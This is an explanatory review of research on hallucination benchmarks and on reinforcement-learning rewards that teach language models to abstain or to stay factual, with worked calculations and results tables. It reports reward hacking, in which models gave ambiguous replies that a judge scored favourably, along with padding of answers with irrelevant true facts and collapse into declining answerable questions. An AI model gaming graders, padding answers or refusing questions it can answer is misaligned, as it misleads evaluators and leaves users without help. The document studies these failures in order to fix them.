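The hallucination rate leaves out correct answers. A rate of 50% means that when a model failed to give the correct answer, it gave a wrong one half the time, not that half of all its answers were false.

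Models are told that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly, but not that the penalty for a wrong answer is 1. When the test launched in November 2025, most models guessed far too often for that penalty. Only three of 36 had a net score above zero, led by Claude 4.1 Opus with 4.8, so a model that refused every question would have come fourth. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version could reduce the penalty to 0.5.

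Scores have risen a lot since then. On 1 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which uses a revised and harder set of questions. It had a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Google has since released another model in the family, Gemini 4 Neon, so the order may have changed.

Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Its net score of 46 implies that about 22% of its answers were wrong, which leaves 10% partially correct or unanswered. Carbon's hallucination rate was 11%. If x is its share of correct answers, its share of wrong ones is 0.11(1 − x), and

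x − 0.11(1 − x) = 0.54

This gives about 59% correct and 5% wrong. Per hundred questions, Carbon gave nine fewer correct answers than Fable and seventeen fewer wrong ones. Which of them did better depends on the penalty for wrong answers.

| Cost of a wrong answer | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68 | 59 |
| 0.5 | 57 | 56 |
| 1 | 46 | 54 |
| 3 | 2 | 45 |
| 9 | −130 | 18 |

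The two models score the same when the penalty for a wrong answer is slightly more than half the credit for a correct one. With the penalty of 0.5 that Jackson and colleagues suggested, they would be practically tied. For a lawyer who sets the penalty at 3, Fable's answers would be worth little more than no answers at all. But the models had not been told about the heavier penalties in the lower rows when they answered. If Fable had been told that an error would lose 9 points, it would probably have answered fewer questions, as the four models in the SimpleQA experiment generally did.

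The hallucination rate can mislead even more than accuracy, because a model that declines every question gets a perfect rate of 0%. On an older board, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a tiny model called MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, presumably because it declined nearly everything it didn't know. On the November board, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%. Its net score was outside the top three, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

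A model's hallucination rate can also get worse when the model learns more. If Fable learned the answers to the 10% of questions that it got neither right nor wrong, it would have 78% correct and still 22% wrong. Its net score would rise from 46 to 56, but its hallucination rate would rise from 69% to 100%, because wrong answers would make up all of its responses that weren't correct.

This affects the company's headline ranking, the Intelligence Index. The October 2026 version gives AA-Omniscience 15% of the weight, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for "non-hallucination" (Artificial Analysis, 2026). If non-hallucination is 100% minus the hallucination rate, Fable's extra knowledge would lower the test's contribution to its index score from 8.4 points to 7.8. Using the net score would avoid this drop.

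The index gives developers some reason to reduce guessing, and other tests are changing in the same direction. Artificial Analysis has also adapted HLE's multiple-choice questions by adding an option to decline. This option discourages guessing only if declining scores better than a wrong answer.

OpenAI's models have improved on this measure. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate was 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while its accuracy was 4 points higher. The consistency check in the *Nature* experiment made models lose correct answers along with wrong ones, but a model that knows more can make up the loss. The Artificial Analysis test penalizes errors, so the improvement is compatible with the view that scoring shapes behavior. It also shows that a developer can greatly reduce guessing while many other tests still reward it.

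### Answers longer than a name or a date

AA-Omniscience tells models to give "JUST the answer (no explanation)", so a model can only answer or abstain, and it gets no credit for a useful answer between the two. In one example that Jackson and colleagues give their AI grader, the question is who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy, and the correct answer is Carl Ginet. If a model replies that it doesn't know, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet, the reply counts as no answer, although it narrows the search to two people. The answer "25" for coal coke also earns nothing, although it is good enough for many purposes.

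The theory also has trouble with longer answers. OpenAI's researchers count a whole biography as an error if it contains any falsehood, though they add that it would be natural to consider how many errors there are. Suppose a model could make 20 independent claims about someone, each with a 95% chance of being true, and the instructions set t at 0.75. If the test applies t to each claim, the model should make all 20. If the test applies t to the whole biography, the model should make at most five, because the chance that every claim is true is 77% with five claims and 74% with six. Its expected score is highest if it gives only the fact it is surest of, because a correct biography earns 1 point however much it contains.

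## Training models to say they do not know

Developers can penalize wrong answers in training as well as in tests. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026; first appeared September 2025) trained models with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Another language model checked the answers. The questions have short answers, so the model makes one claim or none.

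### How a group of answers becomes a training signal

TruthRL uses group relative policy optimization, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model answers each question several times and training compares the answers with one another. Each answer gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

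Suppose eight attempts at a question produce two correct answers, three abstentions and three wrong answers, with rewards of 1, 0 and −1 respectively. The average reward is (2 − 3)/8 = −0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.78, so an abstention has an advantage of 0.125/0.78 = 0.16. A right-or-wrong reward would also give abstentions −1, making the average −0.5 and the standard deviation 0.87.

| | Advantage with TruthRL's reward | Advantage with a right-or-wrong reward |
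|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | +1.44 | +1.73 |
| Abstention | +0.16 | −0.58 |
| Wrong answer | −1.12 | −0.58 |

Under TruthRL's reward, abstention has a negative advantage only when correct answers outnumber wrong ones. For example, if the model is correct in five attempts, abstains in two and is wrong in one, the average reward is 0.5 and an abstention has an advantage of −0.71. Wei and colleagues say that any group with a correct answer penalizes abstention, but abstention still has a positive advantage in the group in the table, which has two correct answers.

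### Results against a right-or-wrong reward

Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, then tested them on CRAG and three other sets, with and without retrieved documents. The table gives Llama's averages over the four sets.

| | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| With documents: before training | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| With documents: right-or-wrong reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
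| With documents: TruthRL | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |
| Without documents: before training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Without documents: right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Without documents: TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

When the models were given documents, TruthRL's model gave 7.8 fewer correct answers per hundred questions than the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward, but also 28.9 fewer wrong ones. TruthRL is therefore the better choice if a wrong answer does more than 27% as much harm as a correct answer does good. On the CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, TruthRL's model abstained 84.5% of the time, while the other model was wrong nearly every time.

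The benefit was smaller for a stronger model. On CRAG, the net score (correct minus wrong) rose by 25.5 points for a 3-billion-parameter Llama but by only 10.9 points for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, which made fewer errors to begin with.

### A threshold fixed at one half

TruthRL's reward subtracts as much for an error as it adds for a correct answer. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that this fixes the stopping threshold at 0.5. A model that follows this threshold would answer when it is 51% sure, whether the question is about a drug dose or pub-quiz trivia.

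TIAR makes the reward for abstaining depend on the share of the model's other attempts at the question that were correct. If that share is p̂, abstaining is worth 1 − 2p̂, which is +1 when every attempt failed and −1 when every attempt succeeded. Using this value directly as the reward raises the group's average reward on hard questions, which lowers the advantage of the rare correct answers. In a trial, it cut accuracy from 67.1% to 66.3%. TIAR therefore calculates advantages from TruthRL's rewards and then adds 1 − 2p̂ to the advantage of each abstention. In the group with two correct and three wrong answers, p̂ is 0.4 and an abstention's advantage rises from 0.16 to 0.36. In the group with five correct and one wrong, it falls from −0.71 to −1.37.

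This strengthens the incentives both to answer and to abstain but doesn't move the threshold. Answering earns an expected 2p − 1 and abstaining earns 1 − 2p, so abstaining is still better only when p < 0.5. The measured benefit is also small. TIAR beat TruthRL's reward on 17 of 31 test sets on a score that combines the precision and recall of abstentions. Pan and colleagues trained each version once, and a weaker adjustment of 0.3(1 − 2p̂) did worse than both no adjustment and the full one, so much of the difference could be chance.

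Setting the reward for abstaining at 2t − 1 moves the threshold to any chosen t. Pan and colleagues describe a method by Wu and colleagues that lets the user choose t in this way. But other experiments suggest that a trained model may respond only weakly to such a setting. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* trained Qwen3-14B with a threshold stated in each question and a matching penalty for errors. Raising the stated threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 reduced the share of trivia questions the model answered by only 2.0 percentage points, compared with 2.2 points for a control model whose penalty never changed.

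Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, trained TruthRL models with abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, which should make them answer only when their confidence exceeds 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 respectively. In eight of nine combinations of model and test, the share of questions answered varied by less than 5 percentage points. Wei and colleagues had found a larger effect on CRAG, where abstentions rose from 15.4% to 24.0% and then 33.7%.

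The division by the standard deviation may explain some of this weak control. In a group with seven wrong answers and one abstention, the abstention's advantage is √7 ≈ 2.65 whether abstaining earns 0 or −0.9, because the gap between the two rewards and the standard deviation shrink in proportion. Likewise, in a group with one wrong answer and seven abstentions, the wrong answer's advantage is about −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 or 9. In groups like these, developers can change the rewards without changing what the model learns.

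### The abstention trap

Training can also make a model abstain far more than intended. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) used TruthRL's reward to train Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, without giving it documents to consult. With batches of 64 questions, the model soon abstained from everything. All its answers to a question then earned the same reward, so every advantage was zero and learning stopped. With larger batches, accuracy still dropped early in training.

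Gao and colleagues call this the abstention trap. They found that most of the groups that could teach the model when to abstain contained only abstentions and wrong answers. Abstaining always has a positive advantage in these groups, so early training mostly teaches the model to abstain, before it has learned to find more correct answers.

KARL rewards abstaining only when no response in a group of responses is correct. In that case, abstaining earns +1 and a wrong answer earns −1. Otherwise, a correct answer earns +1, while abstentions and wrong answers both earn −1. In the first of two training stages, half the questions use an ordinary right-or-wrong reward, under which the model learns nothing from a group with no correct answer. In the second stage, all questions use the new reward.

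| Natural Questions | Llama: correct | Llama: wrong | Qwen2.5 7B: correct | Qwen2.5 7B: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.7% | 55.3% | 23.0% | 44.5% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 56.3% | 43.7% | 37.0% | 63.0% |
| TruthRL's reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 11.9% | 5.1% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 26.3% | 24.2% |

KARL kept more correct answers than TruthRL's reward did, but it also kept more wrong ones. For Llama, 60% of the extra answers were correct, so they help if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than 1.5 times the credit for a correct one. For Qwen, only 43% were correct, and the extra answers lowered the net score from 6.8 to 2.1. Gao and colleagues rank KARL first for both models, using a reliability score that penalizes heavy abstention.

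KARL's reward is lenient because it counts abstaining as a mistake if even one of the model's eight attempts at the question is correct. A model with a 20% chance of being right on each attempt has an 83% chance of getting at least one of the eight right.

Gao and colleagues also found that training produced ambiguous replies, a form of reward hacking, when a single judge model decided whether each reply was correct, wrong or an abstention. The judge could count these replies as correct if they happened to contain the answer and as abstentions otherwise. KARL avoids this by first searching the reply for phrases such as "I don't know".

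### Why a model may not recover

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, show mathematically how a model can get stuck. Suppose it answers with probability a, its answers are right with probability q, and an error costs λ. An internal score v determines a through the logistic function. The expected reward then pushes v by

a(1 − a) × [q − λ(1 − q)]

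The term in brackets is positive whenever answering is worthwhile. But the factor in front of it falls from 0.25 when the model answers half the time to about 0.001 when it answers one question in a thousand. A model that hardly ever answers therefore gets almost no evidence that answering would be worthwhile.

The penalty for drifting from the starting model ought to pull it back. If β is the weight of that penalty and v₀ is the starting score, the pull is

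−a(1 − a) × β(v − v₀)

This is multiplied by the same factor as the push from the reward, so the two vanish together. The total penalty is also small. For a model that starts with a 94% chance of answering each question, the penalty for never answering is β × ln(1/0.06). With β = 0.001, the weight Gao and colleagues used, that is about 0.003 points per question.

In this analysis, collapse can occur only if answering every question would lose points on average, the model has the option to abstain during training, and it relies on the same limited mechanism to choose whether to abstain on different questions. Because the mechanism is shared, losses on hard questions can stop the model from answering easy ones. Meanwhile, the average reward rises towards zero, so a developer who watches only the reward will see an apparent improvement.

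Che and colleagues tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, using a mix of easy and hard questions on which answering everything would lose points. On 500 easy questions, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps in all three runs. The model still got 94% to 97% right when forced to respond. When the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000. A 7-billion-parameter model's probability of answering also collapsed within ten steps, but it recovered after more than 6,000.

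Their repair is to have the model answer every question during training and report its confidence, r. With Y = 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

αY + 1 − (Y − r)²

The expected reward is highest when the model's reported confidence, r, equals its true chance of being right. The weight on correctness, α, has to be above 1. With α = 0, a model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence gets an expected reward of 0.79, while one that is always wrong and reports 0% confidence gets 1. With α = 2, the first gets 1.39 and the second still gets 1. The system abstains only in use, by withholding answers whose confidence is below a threshold that the developer can change at any time.

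With this reward, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the share of easy questions it would answer rose from 47% to about 80%. Che and colleagues used a separate probe to read the model's confidence from its internal activations, so they didn't test whether the reward can teach a model to state its confidence in words. They also made the model choose with its first token whether to answer or refuse, whereas an ordinary model can express doubt at any point.

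### Why TruthRL avoided the trap

Che and colleagues suggest that TruthRL's training questions probably didn't meet the conditions for collapse. The published scores mostly support this. On CRAG with documents, Llama's net score before training was 5.3, so answering gained points on average. On Natural Questions without documents, where Gao and colleagues saw the collapse, the net score was −16.6. This may also be why KARL's first stage helps. Training Llama for accuracy alone raised its net score on Natural Questions to 12.6, so answering every question no longer lost points on average.

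Wei and colleagues also produced a near-collapse when they replaced the judge model with a rule-based checker. The trained model gave wrong answers to 3.6% of questions and correct answers to almost none, and abstained from the rest. A strict checker probably rejects many correct answers because of their wording, so the model earns more reward by abstaining.

TruthRL's results without documents are harder to explain. Llama and Qwen started with net scores of −4.4 and −17.4 on CRAG, but after training they answered 55% and 34% of the questions. Small batches can't be the whole cause of collapse either, since Pan and colleagues saw no collapse when they trained with TruthRL's reward in batches of 64 for 20 steps.

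### Deciding after the answer is written

Two papers from October 2026 leave the decision to abstain to something other than the model that answers. Zhang and colleagues train a model with a right-or-wrong reward, then withhold its least certain answers. One of their measures of certainty is a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether an answer is correct. To compare this method with TruthRL, they adjust the certainty threshold until both answer the same share of questions. The table shows averages over three sets of factual questions.

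| | Share answered | Errors among answers: TruthRL | Errors among answers: accuracy training, then probe | Errors among answers: probe only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48% | 28.6% | 28.4% | 34.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50% | 28.1% | 24.2% | 29.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 24.1% | 25.6% | 29.7% |

With two of the three models, a version that never learned to abstain did about as well as TruthRL. With Qwen3, the only one designed for reasoning, it did better. This helps explain TruthRL's success. Of the questions that TruthRL's models declined, the models had got 84.3% wrong before training. For another method, which samples several answers and withholds those whose meanings vary most, the figure was 84.6%, with no further training. TruthRL beat that method mainly by giving more correct answers, which ordinary accuracy training also achieves.

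*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* left Qwen3-14B unchanged and trained a separate selector to judge its answers. It compared the selector's score with the model's own rating of each answer, adjusted to match how often the model was right. The researchers trained the selector and adjusted both scores on TriviaQA, then tested them on new TriviaQA questions and on Natural Questions.

| Questions and threshold | Own rating: answered | Own rating: errors among answers | Selector: answered | Selector: errors among answers |
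|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, 0.65 | 40.2% | 23.0% | 41% | 16.2% |
| TriviaQA, 0.85 | 0.1% | 0% | 20.9% | 11.3% |
| Natural Questions, 0.65 | 21.2% | 63.2% | 14.7% | 45.7% |
| Natural Questions, 0.85 | 0.2% | 100% | 4.3% | 33.8% |

On TriviaQA, the selector's error rates were within the thresholds' limits of 35% and 15%. On Natural Questions they were well above those limits, so the system would have scored higher by declining every question. Part of the shortfall came from grading that required an exact match with a reference answer. A review of 150 responses found 40 correct ones that the grader had marked wrong, and correcting those grades raised the selector's score on Natural Questions to nearly zero. Keeping the decision outside the model makes the threshold easy to change, but the threshold won't reliably limit errors if the confidence estimates are inaccurate on new kinds of question.

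### Signals inside the model

A separate selector can help only if the model's activations contain information that its own replies don't use. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, found such information in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They gave the models a mix of answerable questions and questions that had no definite answer or lacked the necessary evidence. Just before each model wrote its first token, they took the highest score of any token that could begin an answer and subtracted the highest score of any token that could begin an abstention. A positive difference indicates that the model is about to answer, and the sign matched what the model did 97.6% of the time.

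An answerable question had a higher margin than an unanswerable one about 81% of the time, so the models could partly distinguish the two. But the margin was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions.

To find out why, Nguyen and colleagues trained adjustable switches on each network's components and identified the ones that affect the margin most. A median of 5% of the components mattered. Those that favor answering tend to come in earlier layers, while those that favor abstaining act mostly in the last fifth of the network and are often too weak to reverse the decision. Multiplying the output of the answering components by ten almost eliminated needless abstentions, but multiplying that of the abstaining components by a thousand still left many unsupported answers.

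The two sets of components don't simply have opposite effects, though. Removing the answering components made models switch from abstaining to answering far more often than the reverse. Those components also seem to help a model distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

A small network that took these components directly as input made the right choice 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the sign of the margin, and cut needless abstentions from 32% of answerable questions to 13%. This supports using a separate selector. But the only unanswerable questions in the study were ones that nobody could answer from what the model was given. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test whether the same components respond when a question has a definite answer that the model doesn't know, such as a birthday it has never seen.

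## Training on a reward for factual accuracy

TruthRL and the methods that followed it deal with short answers. In longer answers, such as a biography or a medical explanation, a model also chooses how many claims to make and what they are about. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) present a reward for these answers in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. They developed it at Meta, released the paper in August 2025 and revised it in July 2026.

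### Two ways to score well with a poor answer

A model can be rewarded for precision, the share of its claims that are supported. An automatic checker called VeriScore can measure this by searching Google for evidence on each claim. But this reward encourages short answers, because a model can reach 100% precision far more easily with one safe fact than with fifty facts. Rewarding precision alone similarly led InstructBLIP to mention very few objects in a picture.

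Adding a reward for the number of supported claims creates a different problem, because a model can earn it with correct facts that don't answer the question. In one of Meta's early experiments, a model answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" by saying that he is an immigration attorney, that details of his work were not readily available, and that it could say more about immigration law. It then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer had high precision and plenty of detail, but it contained only one fact about Wildes. In the extreme case, a model could recite the same accurate Wikipedia article in reply to every question.

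### The reward

Meta's reward therefore has three terms:

reward = F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference answer, otherwise 0)

T is the number of claims in the answer, and F is the number of supported claims. The first term is precision, with 1 added to T to avoid dividing by zero when an answer has no claims. The second rewards detail, but each additional supported claim adds less than the one before. For the third, the original model writes its own answer to the question and then judges which of the two answers is better. It is instructed to ignore length and not to verify facts. λ and μ are the weights on the second and third terms.

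Suppose one answer has 10 claims, all supported, and another has 40 claims, of which 30 are supported. Leaving out the judge, they score as follows:

| | 10 of 10 supported | 30 of 40 supported |
|---|---|---|
| First term | 10/11 = 0.909 | 30/41 = 0.732 |
| log(1 + F) | 2.398 | 3.434 |
| Total with λ = 0.01 | 0.933 | 0.766 |
| Total with λ = 0.1 | 1.149 | 1.075 |
| Total with λ = 0.2 | 1.389 | 1.419 |

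The longer answer scores higher if λ × (3.434 − 2.398) is greater than 0.909 − 0.732, which means λ has to be above about 0.17. Chen and colleagues tested 0.01 and 0.1, so both settings favor the shorter answer before the judge's verdict is counted. They set μ to 0.1, which lets the judge's verdict reverse the result when λ is 0.1, but not when it is 0.01.

The 1 added to T also matters for short answers. A perfect answer with one claim scores only 0.50 on the first term, while one with ten claims scores 0.91. Adding a claim that has probability p of being true changes the expected value of this term by

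(p − F/(T + 1)) / (T + 2)

so the claim is worth adding if p is greater than F/(T + 1). Take the six claims from the stopping-threshold example, with probabilities from 0.98 down to 0.40. Plain precision is highest after the first claim, but this version is highest after the fourth.

With this formula, rewarding precision alone can also encourage padding. If F/(T + 1) is 0.7, adding any fact that the model is more than 70% sure of raises the expected reward, even if the fact is irrelevant to the question. A model asked about a lawyer's career could therefore add general facts about immigration law, which are safer than details about the lawyer.

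### Results on six tests

Chen and colleagues first tested two reasoning models from early 2025, whose reasoning training had mainly covered mathematics and programming. QwQ-32B made more supported claims per answer than Qwen 2.5 32B, its counterpart without this training (27.3 against 21.9), but its precision was lower (38.3% against 51.4%). DeepSeek-R1 did worse than DeepSeek-V3 on both measures, with 27.0 supported claims against 30.7 and a precision of 44.7% against 55.0%. GPT-4o, acting as judge, still preferred QwQ-32B's answers to its counterpart's 68.0% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's to DeepSeek-V3's 55.0% of the time.

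The researchers suspected that training on mathematics and code had neglected facts, so they trained Llama 3.1 8B to reason about facts before answering. Llama 4 wrote 7,000 practice questions, of which 3,000 were used for an initial round of fine-tuning and 4,000 for reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning used a version of group relative policy optimization, with four answers to each question. This was practical only because the researchers had cut VeriScore's checking time from about two minutes per answer to under five seconds.

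Averaged over six tests, precision rose from 45.0% to 68.1% after training. Supported claims per answer rose from 23.5 to 29.0, while unsupported claims fell by about half, from 22.1 to 10.8. If the supported claims are as useful as before, the new answers are better no matter how much weight a reader gives to errors. GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's 54.4% of the time.

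The gain in detail was uneven. The number of supported claims hardly changed on LongFact (36.8 to 37.2) or FAVA (30.7 to 30.8), but it rose from 7.8 to 20.2 on Factory-Hard, a set of questions chosen because models struggle with them. It would be odd for a model to find the most new material on the questions it knew least about. Factory-Hard was also the only test on which GPT-4o preferred the original model, where the trained model's win rate was 47.1%. Both results would make sense if the model was padding its answers to hard questions with easy facts, as it did with Leon Wildes. The average gain may also be slightly smaller than reported, because the original model's six counts average 24.1, not 23.5.

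An example about Bellevue Hospital in New York shows the kind of detail that training removes. The original model named a founder, gave a figure for annual emergency visits and listed the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine among the hospital's psychiatrists. The trained model left all of this out and added the hospital's origin as an almshouse and its address, which it gave twice.

### What each term contributed

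Chen and colleagues trained versions with different combinations of the three terms. All the figures are averages over the six tests.

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
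| Precision and judge | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The main results come from the fourth row, where λ is zero. Meta's best-known version therefore has no reward for detail, although the paper describes the reward as having three parts.

Rewarding precision alone didn't shorten the answers here, despite the paper's warning that it can. The number of supported claims rose to 30.0. The original model's F/(T + 1) was only about 0.5, so at first almost any claim more likely true than false would have raised the reward. The low win rate suggests that some of the new claims were irrelevant.

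Adding a small reward for detail further improved precision and detail but lowered the win rate. The researchers found that these answers contained more general statements that were true but less relevant. The increase in detail is surprisingly large for such a small reward. With λ at 0.01, going from 30.0 to 38.3 supported claims adds 0.0024 to the reward, the same as raising precision by about a quarter of a percentage point. The paper reports one result per setting and no measure of variation between runs, so chance may account for part of the increase.

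The judge brought the win rate back above 50% but lowered precision by 1.6 points. With the judge in place, raising λ from 0 to 0.1 added 15.2 supported claims and 6.2 unsupported ones. By the stopping rule, this is worthwhile if an error does less than about 2.5 times as much harm as a true claim does good. But the detail term rewards relevant and irrelevant facts equally, and the win rate fell to 45.7%, probably because many of the added claims were of little use to someone who had asked about something else. If a true claim does only a tenth as much good as an error does harm, the rule's threshold is 0.91.

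### Preference pairs of equal length

Meta's paper also includes two methods that use less compute and don't calculate rewards during training. The first was also the initial stage of training for the main model. The original model wrote ten answers to each question, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the most precise one. Precision rose to 55.9%, but the number of supported claims fell by a quarter, to 17.5. Selecting for precision did reduce detail here, although the switch to a new reasoning format may have contributed.

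The second method trained that model further with direct preference optimization. For each question, the researchers chose the pair of answers with the largest gap in precision, as long as the gap was more than 10 points and the preferred answer's length was within 10% of the other's. More precise answers tend to be shorter because they leave out false statements. Without the limit on length, the model could learn to be brief instead of accurate.

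With 3,700 such pairs, precision reached 67.8%, almost as high as with reinforcement learning, and supported claims recovered to 25.7. But the win rate was only 37.8%, because matching the lengths preserved the amount of detail without preserving relevance. The fairest comparison is with reinforcement learning on precision alone, which had a win rate of 43.5%. Much of the main model's advantage over training on the pairs therefore comes from the judge, which a preference method could also use.

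### Fine-tuning on what a model believes

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) describes a method that needs no reward. A model writes ten answers about each subject, and another model splits them into claims. A probe of the first model's activations then predicts which claims are true. The researchers delete the other claims, merge what remains into a paragraph and fine-tune the first model on it. If nothing remains, the model learns to say that it doesn't know much about the subject.

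The table shows results for biographies by Mistral 7B. The number of claims counts only answers in which the model didn't abstain.

| Training text | Precision | Claims per answer | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% |
| Wikipedia text | 54.9% | 10.1 | 26.9% |
| Model's own claims, chosen at random | 53.4% | 12.5 | 28.5% |
| Model's own claims, supported by Wikipedia | 69.5% | 11.2 | 27.6% |
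| Model's own claims, accepted by the probe | 76.6% | 10.5 | 29.3% |

The probe did better than checking against Wikipedia, even though Wikipedia supported only 85.6% of the claims the probe accepted. The researchers think that true but unfamiliar facts teach a model to make claims about things it doesn't know. FLAME's pilot study with retrieved documents had suggested the same thing.

Random selection produced about half of the gain, so a large part of the improvement came from saying less. Multiplying precision by the number of claims suggests that supported claims fell from about 19 to 8 per answer and unsupported ones from about 44 to 2 or 3. Ignoring abstentions, this trade is worthwhile if an error does at least a quarter as much harm as a true claim does good.

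The remaining claims also became vaguer. When the probe and the Wikipedia check disagreed, the claims that only the probe accepted were shorter, averaging 5.8 words against 7.0. For the geologist Karl Georg von Raumer, the probe accepted "Raumer published books" and rejected the claim that he became a professor at the University of Halle. Two people rated 100 of the finished biographies for detail on a scale from 0 to 2, and the average was 0.95. One that scored 0 read "Kurt Eberhard came to prominence." That sentence is very likely to be true and counts as a supported claim, but it tells the reader almost nothing.

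### A checklist of facts

One way to reward relevant detail is to list in advance the facts an answer should contain. Li, Wang and colleagues at Baidu did this in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025). An untrained model answered each question eight times, and a verifier compared its claims with Wikipedia. Removing duplicates and minor points left about 11 supported facts per question. The researchers rewarded a new answer for including these facts and for not contradicting them. A separate model, trained on the verified claims, scored the truthfulness of everything in the answer, so training needed no web searches.

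They tested the parts separately on Qwen2.5 14B. Coverage here is the number of supported claims divided by a target of 32 for LongWiki and 64 for LongFact. The win rate is against the untrained model.

| Reward | LongWiki: coverage | LongWiki: precision | LongFact: coverage | LongFact: precision | LongFact: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 66.1% | 43.5% | 61.4% | 68.5% | – |
| Checklist only | 67.8% | 42.4% | 72.9% | 67.2% | 95.0% |
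| Truthfulness only | 36.9% | 72.4% | 63.3% | 79.3% | 36.8% |
| Both | 68.1% | 55.2% | 77.6% | 70.4% | 94.6% |

Rewarding truthfulness alone nearly halved coverage on LongWiki but slightly raised it on LongFact. Whether such a reward shortens answers seems to depend on both the questions and the reward formula, which may be why Meta's precision-only model didn't start giving brief answers.

The checklist may be more elaborate than necessary. In a second set of runs, which started from a model that already had some fine-tuning, Li and colleagues compared it with a simpler reward that combined precision with a count of claims. On a joint score for precision and coverage, the checklist method led by 0.651 to 0.610 on LongWiki, but by only 0.692 to 0.685 on LongFact. The checklist also contains only what the untrained model could already say, so training on it can help the model express its knowledge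 more fully but can't add to that knowledge.

In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B on medical questions with a checklist as the only reward. Coverage of the checklist rose from 22.6% to 35.7%, but precision fell from 46.6% to 25.5% and answers became nearly four times as long. A judge preferred the new answers to the old ones only 3.1% of the time. Adding two checklist items on correctness and avoiding padding raised this rate to only 4.3%.

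Their solution is to redefine precision so that a sentence counts only if it is both correct and necessary. Each checklist item is worth one point of credit, split equally among the sentences that address it, and a sentence with too little credit is considered unnecessary. Sentences that repeat the same point therefore each earn less, and a true fact about immigration law would earn nothing if the checklist were about Leon Wildes. Training with a reward that combined this precision with coverage gave 32.5% coverage, 53.2% precision and a 68.0% win rate.

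Ryu and colleagues combined precision and coverage with a harmonic mean, as in the joint score for image descriptions. When they used a simple average instead, precision was 2.1 points higher but coverage was 6.3 points lower, which is consistent with the trouble *BalCapRL* had when summing rewards. Meta's reward also sums its terms.

### A penalty for thin answers

*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by Wang, Yang and colleagues at Peking University and the electronics company Xiaomi, uses a stricter standard of accuracy. A long answer scores 1 if every claim has support and 0 otherwise. A judge then subtracts 0.2 if the answer has no extra detail, 0.1 if it has some, and nothing if it has a lot. An answer loses another 0.2 if its text is garbled or repetitive.

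The density penalty is small compared with the loss from one error. A model that is certain of a bare answer can get a reward of 0.8 by giving it. A rich answer has a higher expected reward only if the chance that it contains no errors is above 80%. If each extra claim is independent and 95% likely to be true, adding four claims meets that threshold (81%), but adding five does not (77%).

Answers did get shorter. The table gives the results for Qwen3 4B, with supported and unsupported claims calculated from the reported totals and precision.

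| | Claims per answer | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 16.6 → 8.0 | 28.7% → 75.7% | 4.8 → 6.1 | 11.8 → 1.9 |
| LongFact | 22.6 → 14.7 | 89.9% → 97.3% | 20.3 → 14.3 | 2.3 → 0.4 |

On biographies, which the model knew little about, training removed many errors and added supported claims. On LongFact, it removed about 3.2 supported claims for every unsupported one, which is worthwhile only if an unsupported claim does more than about 3.2 times as much harm as a supported claim does good.

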